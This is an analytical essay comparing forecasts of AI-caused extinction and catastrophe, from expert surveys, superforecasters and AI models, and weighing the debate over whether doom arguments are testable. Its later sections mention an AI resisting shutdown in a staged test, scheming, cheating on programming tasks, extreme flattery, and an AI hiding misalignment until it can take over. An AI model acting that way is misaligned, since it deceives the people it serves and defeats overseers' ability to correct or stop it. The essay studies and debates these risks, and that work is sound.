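The institute introduced the odds format and the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which made the difference. It would be easy to find nine other examples with odds between 1 in 2 and 1 in 100, and answers might rise again if the survey used those. Either explanation is a problem for surveys of the public, because if a change in presentation can move the median by a factor of 600,000, then neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is what the public believes.

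The effect on experts is less clear. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team but had probably been smaller among tournament participants, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to converting between odds and percentages. A critic replied that even a much smaller effect could turn an expert median of 2% into 1 in 50,000, and that somebody should run the same experiment on experts.

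For extinction by 2030, both groups in the tournament gave percentages far below 1%, so the format didn't stop them from entering tiny numbers. An effect as large as the one among the graduates therefore seems unlikely. A factor of five or ten is much harder to rule out, and the superforecasters' and experts' estimates differ by only a factor of eight.

### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed people who publish research on AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round. The survey team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. Unlike the tournament's experts, most of these researchers do not specialise in risk.

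The researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. Their median answer was 5%, and a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. Journalists and campaigners often quote the result as a 5% chance of extinction, but as with the Summit survey, the median for extinction alone is unknown.

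Grace and colleagues gave other researchers slightly different versions of the question. Adding a deadline of 100 years left the median at 5%. But researchers who were asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI gave a median of 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the outcome should not be more likely by that route than by all routes combined. Different people answered the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves, but naming a specific route seems to have made the outcome feel more likely.

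Wording had a larger effect on forecasts of AI progress. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the researchers expected an even chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. The two events are nearly the same, but the forecasts are almost 70 years apart, which shows that wording affects even people with professional knowledge of AI.

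Katja Grace, who leads the survey, concludes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people with a strong interest in AI risk did not inflate the result. A common objection is that worried researchers were more likely to reply, but she gives good reasons to doubt that this matters much. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%.

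That convincingly answers the charge of bias, but if people who can hardly remember thinking about the subject give the same answer as everyone else, the 5% may have little to do with their expertise. It is also a natural number to choose for something that seems unlikely but not absurd. Grace lists the worry that respondents might say 5% when they mean something far smaller, and the experiment with the college graduates shows why this is a concern. The survey is more useful as evidence against the claim that nobody who works on AI takes the danger seriously, which is one of the uses Grace suggests for it.

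Earlier surveys gave similar results. In 2016 the median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad", with extinction as an example. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a separate survey in 2019 found 2%. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but at the end of October 2025 Grace still described the results as coming soon, and the 2023 answers are now three years old.

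A much smaller survey shows how much the results depend on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience answered a question adapted from the one AI Impacts had used. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The organisers' addition of a phrase about "unimpeded" AI development and two years of AI progress between the surveys may explain some of the difference, but people who go to an event about existential risk are also more likely to believe in it. The median of 25% at the Summit on Existential Security is probably high for a similar reason.

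### What experts forecast in 2026

Since June 2025, the institute has repeatedly surveyed the same group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is less dominated by people who study existential risk than the tournament was. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). That is longer than most surveys take, but far less time than the tournament took.

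The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts of a global catastrophe caused by AI under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

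The median expert puts the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. These forecasts depend heavily on the speed of AI progress. If it is slow, they fall to 0.08%, 1% and 2%. Even if it is so rapid that machines can do everything better than people by 2030, they rise only to 1%, 5% and 10%.

In a 2025 survey wave, experts on average expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario had come closest to what happened. The institute at first presented this figure as the probability of the scenario itself, but changed the wording after readers objected. The two differ because a person could be sure that 23% of a divided panel would choose the rapid scenario and still think that those 23% would be wrong.

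The experts' median for a global catastrophe by 2100 was 12% in 2022 and 5% in the later survey, but different experts answered the two surveys, so the drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The earlier group was a few dozen specialists with many links to effective altruism, while the later one includes economists and policy researchers who may never have thought much about existential risk. LEAP can show changes within its own panel if the same people keep answering the same questions.

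For smaller disasters, the usual order of the groups reversed. Experts gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70%, and the public only 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought the most likely causes were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. Superforecasters therefore do expect serious accidents from AI, but in 2022 they disagreed with the experts about whether it would go on to kill hundreds of millions of people or everyone. A major accident in the next few years would fit both views and would not prove either group wrong about extinction.

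### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also began collecting forecasts from AI models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a public dashboard that updates weekly. Each model searches the web, selects sources to read, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and a list of the sources it relied on. The institute then takes the median forecast of the four models that score highest on an index of AI capabilities, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

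On 10 September, the models' median probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The figures for 2050 and 2100 are two to three times those of the LEAP experts. (Harford's figure of less than 5% by 2050 may come from a later week.) The models' forecasts also varied. For 2050, Opus 5's was 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra's was 7.5%.

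The institute can ask AI models hundreds of related questions, repeat them after every important news story, and ask the same question under different assumptions. A human panel would need weeks to answer all of these. When the institute asked each model to assume that AI capabilities would advance faster than the model expected over the next six months, the median forecast of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

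In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, and the institute argues that AI models' forecasts therefore deserve attention. But the benchmark can only score questions that have resolved, so the models' long-range forecasts are open to the same doubt as those of human superforecasters.

The models' forecasts are also not independent. The models learned from human writing, including decades of argument about AI risk, and they can find the tournament, the LEAP results and Hubinger's post on the web. Their 12.3% for 2100 is almost the same as the AI experts' 12% in 2022. This may be a coincidence, but to treat the agreement as confirmation, we would need to know what the models had read. All four models at the launch came from two companies, and employees of one had just issued the best-known warnings. The models' training could have pushed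 the forecasts up or down, and taking the median wouldn't remove an error that all four share.

### 272 experts and 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the MIT Delphi study, gives much higher figures than any of these. Its highest probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 is 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, followed by 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and about 17% for misaligned AI. Even the figure for false information is 12.8%. All these estimates assume that governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks. With practical, cost-effective measures, the figure falls to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 9% for misaligned AI.

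Much of the difference comes from the study's low threshold for a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial part of the threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion during testing because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Some experts may also think that the damage to democracy or privacy has already begun.

The answer format may have raised the figures further. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea what to expect might give each level 20 points, and so put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%. An expert who thought the chance was one in a million would have had to give the catastrophic level almost nothing, in a format that encourages people to put points in every level. This could be one reason none of the 24 risks has an average below 5%, even with new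 safety measures. Nobody has tested this, but the experiment with odds and percentages makes it reasonable to suspect.

Saeri and colleagues report means rather than medians, so a few very high answers can raise the result. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the mean was more than three times the median. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study also chose which risks they knew enough about to rate, so only 34 to 163 people rated each one. People who specialise in a danger may be especially worried about it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their experts have no proven forecasting record.

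Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 24 figures into one probability. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the experts never estimated a combined probability, and the risks overlap. For example, a cyberattack by an AI with dangerous capabilities could fall under two headings. The study was designed to rank risks and is more useful for that than for estimating their likelihood.

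Saeri and colleagues also omit the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate from their summary of the 2022 tournament, which is probably why the IDM article on their study omits it too.

### Which figures can be compared

The table lists the main results.

| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 tournament | extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts, 2022 tournament | extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
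| 88 superforecasters, 2022 tournament | global catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 2.13% |
| 30 AI experts, 2022 tournament | global catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 12% |
| 912 college graduates, in percentages | extinction from AI | 2100 | 2% |
| the same sample, in odds | extinction from AI | 2100 | 1 in 30 million |
| AI researchers, 2019 survey | "extremely bad" effect of human-level AI, such as extinction | none | 2% |
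| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023, by Grace and colleagues | extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment from AI | none | 5% |
| 59 Summit attendees, 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| audience at a Harvard event | much the same as in the 2023 survey | none | 40–60% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | global catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | global catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 10% |
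| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| four AI models, September 2026 | global catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 12.3% |
| 34–163 experts per risk, by Saeri and colleagues | a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

Only the first two rows and the two for college graduates cover extinction from AI alone. The AI researchers' 5% is not directly comparable to the tournament experts' 3%, because it also includes disempowerment and has no deadline.

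Thresholds that sound alike can be very different. LEAP's smaller disaster and the MIT catastrophe both include losses of $100 billion, but the alternative criterion is 50 deaths for LEAP and a million for MIT. This equates one death with $2 billion in LEAP's definition and $100,000 in MIT's. An AI-caused plane crash would meet LEAP's threshold. The MIT threshold is far easier to reach through financial losses than through deaths.

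The figures can still help us assess Hubinger's claim, because extinction within a few years would also be a global catastrophe. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median LEAP expert puts the chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2050 at 5%. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction alone by 2036 above 10%, which is at least twice as high, for a worse outcome in less than half the time. In 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 0.02%.

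Hubinger's estimate is far above the median in both of the institute's expert groups, though some tournament participants gave estimates at least as high for the whole century. He has seen AI systems that most members of these panels have not. The medians show that he holds a minority view among the people the institute has asked, but not whether the minority or the majority has the better judgement.

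## Does short-term accuracy show whose extinction estimate to trust?

Forecasters who disagree about extinction also answer questions whose outcomes will be known within a few years. If the people who did best on those questions agreed about extinction, their view would deserve extra weight. Forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence agency from 2011 to 2015 showed that track records can be used to identify people who forecast much better than others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes giving more weight to the long-term AI forecasts of people who best predict the next two years of AI, but calls the extension to distant questions an open problem. The organisers of the 2022 tournament have now tried this with their own participants and found that accurate and inaccurate forecasters held much the same range of views about long-term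 risk.

### The tournament's first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The table shows four of the AI results and the probabilities each group gave them in 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Three are scores on standard tests of language models, and the last is a gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

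| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Treated as one, they would favour the experts by only about 3 to 1, rather than the 65 to 1 or so we would get by multiplying the likelihood ratios of four independent results.

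The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both AI and climate, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts may therefore owe part of their success to habitual optimism about their own field's technology.

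Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat two simple formulas, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which such formulas predict well. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat the formula that extends the trend.

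### What a correlation near zero can show

The Forecasting Research Institute then compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so neither sceptics nor worried experts can argue that the most accurate participants agreed with them. An earlier finding from the same tournament was that people who were good at predicting other participants' answers saw less risk of extinction. The new result weakens that finding, because being good at predicting events was not linked to seeing less risk.

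It would be a mistake to conclude that forecasting skill has no bearing on the question. The tournament had 169 participants, and in a group that size chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction, so a weak link could go unnoticed. Luck in the accuracy scores hides a link too. As a rough rule,

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability,

where reliability is the share of the differences in scores that reflects lasting skill. If only a quarter of the differences reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15. Thirty-eight questions, many of them easy, don't separate skill from luck very well, and only some of them were about AI. Someone who forecast the price of hydrogen well may have no particular insight into superintelligence.

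Even a strong correlation between short-term accuracy and extinction estimates would not have shown whose estimate to trust. If the most accurate quarter of participants had all put the probability of extinction near 0.1%, they could still have shared a mistake about superintelligence that no question resolving by 2025 would have revealed.

One of the questions that resolve in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09 to 1. Even a result that clearly favoured the experts would only support their forecasts about the arrival of AGI, and the two groups also disagree about what happens afterwards.

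### Who underestimated AI progress

Forecasts made since the tournament have mostly underestimated AI progress as well. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

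The largest errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Forecasts about money were closer. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

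Todd had argued in early 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. Other reviews are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close. The forecast for the FrontierMath score, for example, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The one large miss was a cybersecurity test, on which models scored 82% rather than the expected 62%. *AI 2027*, a scenario that imagines a very fast route to superintelligence, instead predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, calculates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

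Scores like these depend on what people choose to measure. One popular measure is how long a task an AI model can complete, based on the time a human would need. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. By March she thought this much too low, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But the margin of error on that figure ran from 5 to 66 hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that extrapolations from such tests far exceed what AI manages in practice. At an 80% success rate, they imply tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models complete in the company's own work, and 41 times as long as those at Google. A forecaster could therefore predict every benchmark result correctly and still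 overestimate what AI can do in practice.

### From faster progress to a higher risk

Since superforecasters underestimated AI, it is tempting to infer that their 0.38% for extinction is also too low. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), Dan Williams counts some believers' impressive forecasting records among the reasons to take seriously the view that superintelligence is coming soon. That is reasonable, because those records largely concern the speed of AI progress. An estimate of extinction has a second part. Leaving aside weaker AI,

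P(extinction) = P(superintelligence) × P(extinction if superintelligence arrives).

Suppose a superforecaster puts the chance of superintelligence this century at 40% and the chance of extinction at 0.38%. That implies a 0.95% chance of extinction if superintelligence arrives. Even if news of faster progress raised the 40% to 100%, the extinction estimate would rise only to 0.95%, less than a third of the experts' 3%. News about speed alone could close the gap only if the superforecaster had started with less than a 13% chance of superintelligence. A person who grossly underestimated AI progress could therefore still be right that the risk of extinction is low.

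Faster progress implies a much higher risk only if we also assume something about how dangerous capable AI is. For example, speed itself might be dangerous because it gives developers less time to learn how to control their systems. But fast progress may also bring frightening accidents that lead governments to act. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey on disasters, some forecasters expected such warnings to prompt protective rules before AI killed a tenth of humanity.

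If superforecasters missed AI progress because they assume that the future will resemble the past, the same habit could make them dismiss extinction. This argument is better because it would apply to both parts of the estimate. But the same superforecasters expected too much change on the climate questions, which counts against the argument.

Researchers have tried to estimate the missing premise for one danger, engineered disease. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. This rose to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large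 language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, two safeguards together, including screening customers and orders for suspicious requests, brought the forecasts back close to their original level. The same AI abilities could therefore mean five times the risk or hardly any extra, depending on the safeguards people adopt. These figures are also forecasts that haven't been checked against any epidemic.

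People with good records on AI's abilities have been worse at predicting how society responds. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a 2021 essay predicting events up to 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*. He correctly foresaw chatbots, AI agents and an age of AI assistants, but he also expected a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological zones, which mostly didn't happen. *AI 2027* predicted that China would have merged its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete. One forecaster's hits and misses are a small sample, but they suggest that a good record on benchmarks is weak evidence of accuracy on the part of the extinction estimate that depends on governments.

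### How accuracy falls with distance

Extinction forecasts often cover decades, and hardly anyone has tested forecasts at that range. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, most arguments on the subject are anecdotal, with optimists listing famous successes and pessimists famous failures. A proper experiment takes at least ten years. Researchers could score old predictions instead, but these are often too vague.

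The psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected some long-range forecasts that were precise enough to score. In 1988 and 1997, he asked small groups of specialists and well-educated generalists which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last deadline had passed.

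A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On nuclear weapons, the specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while the generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75, and specialists were no better than generalists. A long time horizon alone therefore doesn't make forecasting hopeless, and the regularity of the causes seems to matter more. Building a bomb has a few well-understood requirements, while borders move for many local reasons.

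These conditions were favourable, since Tetlock and his co-authors deliberately chose things that change slowly. Only three countries on the nuclear list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) went on to declare themselves nuclear powers. The groups had 13 members in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and spent about a minute on each country. Forecasters have much less evidence about an unprecedented event, such as the arrival of superintelligence, than about a government's known weapons programme.

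The 1997 group also answered a question that is more like extinction, whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Chance of nuclear use within | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the 25 years to 2022, so the specialists scored better than the other group. But the two groups gave almost the same forecasts for 50 and 100 years, so picking the more accurate group barely changes the long-range forecast. The better score could also be luck. If the true risk had been 5% a year, there would still have been about a 28% chance of no nuclear attack in those 25 years. If somebody had used a nuclear weapon before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse. Tetlock and colleagues point out that history runs only once, so we can't tell whether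 the true yearly risk was 5% or a billion times smaller.

### Can AI forecasters be trusted further ahead?

AI systems now roughly match superforecasters on short-range questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question on the benchmark scores 50, and one who is always certain and right scores 100. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. He warns that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones, so the comparison relies on an adjustment for difficulty that becomes less reliable over time.

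A head-to-head contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids that problem. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

Neither result helps much in judging forecasts for 2100. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that most questions resolved so far are short-range and have plenty of data, while longer-range questions that need more judgement are still pending. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to play down its AI competitors, but the limitation it describes is real.

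*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), which draws on the blogger Scott Alexander's discussions with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, identifies conditional forecasts as one of the remaining problems. When the institute tested AI models on these about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully grasp the idea. The experts Alexander spoke to think AI is still behind the top superforecasters on conditional forecasts but expect gradual improvement, and a new test is under way. The institute's own dashboard already relies on conditional forecasts by AI models for its finding that faster AI progress multiplies the risk of catastrophe by 1.42.

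Even a perfect conditional forecast may not be enough for governments to decide what to do. For example, they might pause AI development only after a terrifying accident, so the forecast probability of extinction given a pause could be high even though pausing reduces the risk. To separate the effect of pausing from the circumstances that prompt it, a forecaster would have to consider many combinations of background conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but manageable for AI.

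The institute is studying such forecasts with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to measure how likely each outcome is, which they can't do with real history. This could show whether an AI model can tell causes from coincidences, but not whether it understands superintelligence, because Freeciv has fixed rules that people already know.

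AI models have also been poor at forecasting AI. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September. Events given a 5% chance do sometimes happen, but forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. Some experts still doubt that forecasters do especially badly on AI. The dashboard's 12.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 depends on the models' judgment of what AI will be able to do decades from now, and they recently misjudged what it would do within months.

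## What evidence available now bears on the claim?

Forecasting records don't settle whose estimate to trust, so both sides also look for evidence in how today's AI systems behave and how people respond to them. This evidence can't show directly whether superintelligence would kill everyone, but it can justify a higher or lower estimate. However frightening or reassuring an observation seems, it should change an estimate only to the extent that it is more probable on one view than on the other.

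### One finding, two readings

Suppose testers catch a new AI model trying to prevent its own shutdown in a staged test. Alice and Ben both began with a 10% estimate that people will lose control of superintelligence, which is odds of 1 to 9. They revise it by the same rule,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

but with different likelihoods. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

Alice sees the behaviour as a sign that training is failing. She gives the finding an 80% chance if people are going to lose control and a 40% chance if they aren't. Her likelihood ratio is 2 to 1, so her odds double to 2 to 9, or about 18%. Ben thinks that an AI that was going to escape control would probably hide such behaviour, and that catching it shows the tests work. He gives the finding a 30% chance if people are going to lose control and a 60% chance if they aren't, so his odds halve to 1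 to 18, or about 5%.

| | Before the test | If testers catch the behaviour | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10% | 18% | 4% |
| Ben | 10% | 5% | 16% |

The two disagree about how an AI would behave on its way to becoming dangerous, and this test can't show which of them is right. Both have read the result and handled the probabilities correctly.

If a bad result makes Alice more worried, a clean one has to make her less worried. Ben, who finds a bad result reassuring, has to find a clean one alarming. Someone who expects to be more worried whatever the testers find has made a mistake, because they should be more worried already. It helps to ask people for their likelihoods before a test, because afterwards they can choose whichever numbers suit them.

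Both estimates also cover only loss of control, not extinction. If Alice and Ben each think that loss of control would have a one in four chance of leading to extinction, the finding raises Alice's estimate of extinction from 2.5% to 4.5% and lowers Ben's to 1.3%.

### Does the theory of doom predict anything?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI will almost certainly cause human extinction. They think training methods like today's will give AI preferences very unlike ours, and that once such an AI is more powerful than people, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

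Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that nobody can test this theory. The three founded Mechanize, which sells environments for training AI models, so they would lose business if governments stopped AI development, as the book urges. Although this financial interest is a reason to check their argument, the argument is strong.

The theory's critics would accept evidence short of a murderous superintelligence. They expect existing models to provide some, because the theory is about what training does to an AI's preferences and companies have already trained many models. If the theory makes predictions only about superintelligence, they write, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". Popper would have called such a theory unscientific. It would also assign every observation before superintelligence the same probability as its rivals do, so none of those observations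 could support it.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in their online appendix, which lists six kinds of AI misbehaviour, including scheming in tests, cheating on programming tasks, extreme flattery and conversations that drove users into delusion. They write that these cases look "just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts". Barnett and colleagues reply that scheming, cheating and flattery are distinctly human. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that the millions of people who use AI every day rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

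Yudkowsky and Soares regard an AI's friendliness as weak evidence, because companies train it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning would justify suspicion of anyone. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison everybody, but we don't believe that without specific evidence. The comparison isn't quite fair, since we have long experience of coworkers and none of AI that is more capable than people.

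Still, if misbehaviour supports the theory and good behaviour doesn't weaken it, nothing an AI does before superintelligence could be evidence against it. Barnett and colleagues compare this way of arguing to theology. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares reason at length about immensely powerful beings that don't exist, explain them through parables, and conclude that the world will end.

Yudkowsky and Soares could defend part of their position by pointing out that we can learn more about an AI from misbehaviour that persists despite training than from friendliness that companies train for. Similarly, we learn little about a shop assistant's character from a smile, which is part of the job, and much more from a theft. But anyone who argues this way must accept that the theory becomes less probable if misbehaviour disappears as AI becomes more capable.

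Yudkowsky may not accept a successful repair as evidence against his view. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, in which the forum user S.K. replies to that essay line by line, quotes him on AI that drives users into psychosis. He sees a "decent chance" that companies will bring the problem under control with patches that "push the weirdness further from view". If a successful repair only hides the problem, it is hard to see what a developer could do to reassure him.

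The two sides also disagree about the book's main analogy, which compares training to evolution. Nobody could easily have predicted that evolution would produce people who enjoy ice cream, and Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's mature preferences will be just as hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can only select genomes, which contain nothing that an animal learns during its life, while training adjusts every connection in an AI's network. They think training is more like raising a child, who usually absorbs the values of the surrounding culture. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of their essay objects that developers adjust those connections using a simple measure of success, which they choose largely by trial and error, so they have much less control over an AI's goals than access to every connection suggests.

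### Dangers without early signs

Another reply is that a dangerous AI might behave well until it could take over. S.K. points out that no known AI model can do that or survive without people, so a model that destroyed humanity would gain nothing. If that is right, we should expect current models to behave harmlessly whether or not later systems will be dangerous. This is a good answer to the argument from millions of harmless conversations, but it also means that people worried about extinction can't cite those conversations as evidence.

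Mathematical models may not help much either. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine the hypothesis that almost any goal, if an AI pursues it far enough, leads to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. They list conditions a model would have to meet to be useful for evaluating arguments for the hypothesis, and warn that the underlying dynamics "might be invisible to current scientific methods", whether or not the risk is real. Nobody should test the hypothesis by experiment, because that would mean building an AI that could cause human extinction.

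Yudkowsky and Soares add that the first real test may be fatal, because engineers can only test their ideas on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and those ideas must then work the first time on AI that is strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues don't expect such a sharp line between the two. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They argue that AI will pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can see what goes wrong and correct it, as they did with cars and planes.

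The middle stage helps only if people notice the failures and if later systems fail in similar ways. S.K. cites the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a company improves its AI one version at a time but overlooks a model's misalignment because nobody can read its reasoning. The scenario is fictional, so it isn't evidence that this will happen, but it shows that gradual progress alone wouldn't guarantee a warning.

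A claim can also be true even if it is hard to test. If nobody can test the prediction that superintelligence will kill everyone, the prediction that it will spare us is also untestable, and the lack of a test can't be evidence against both.

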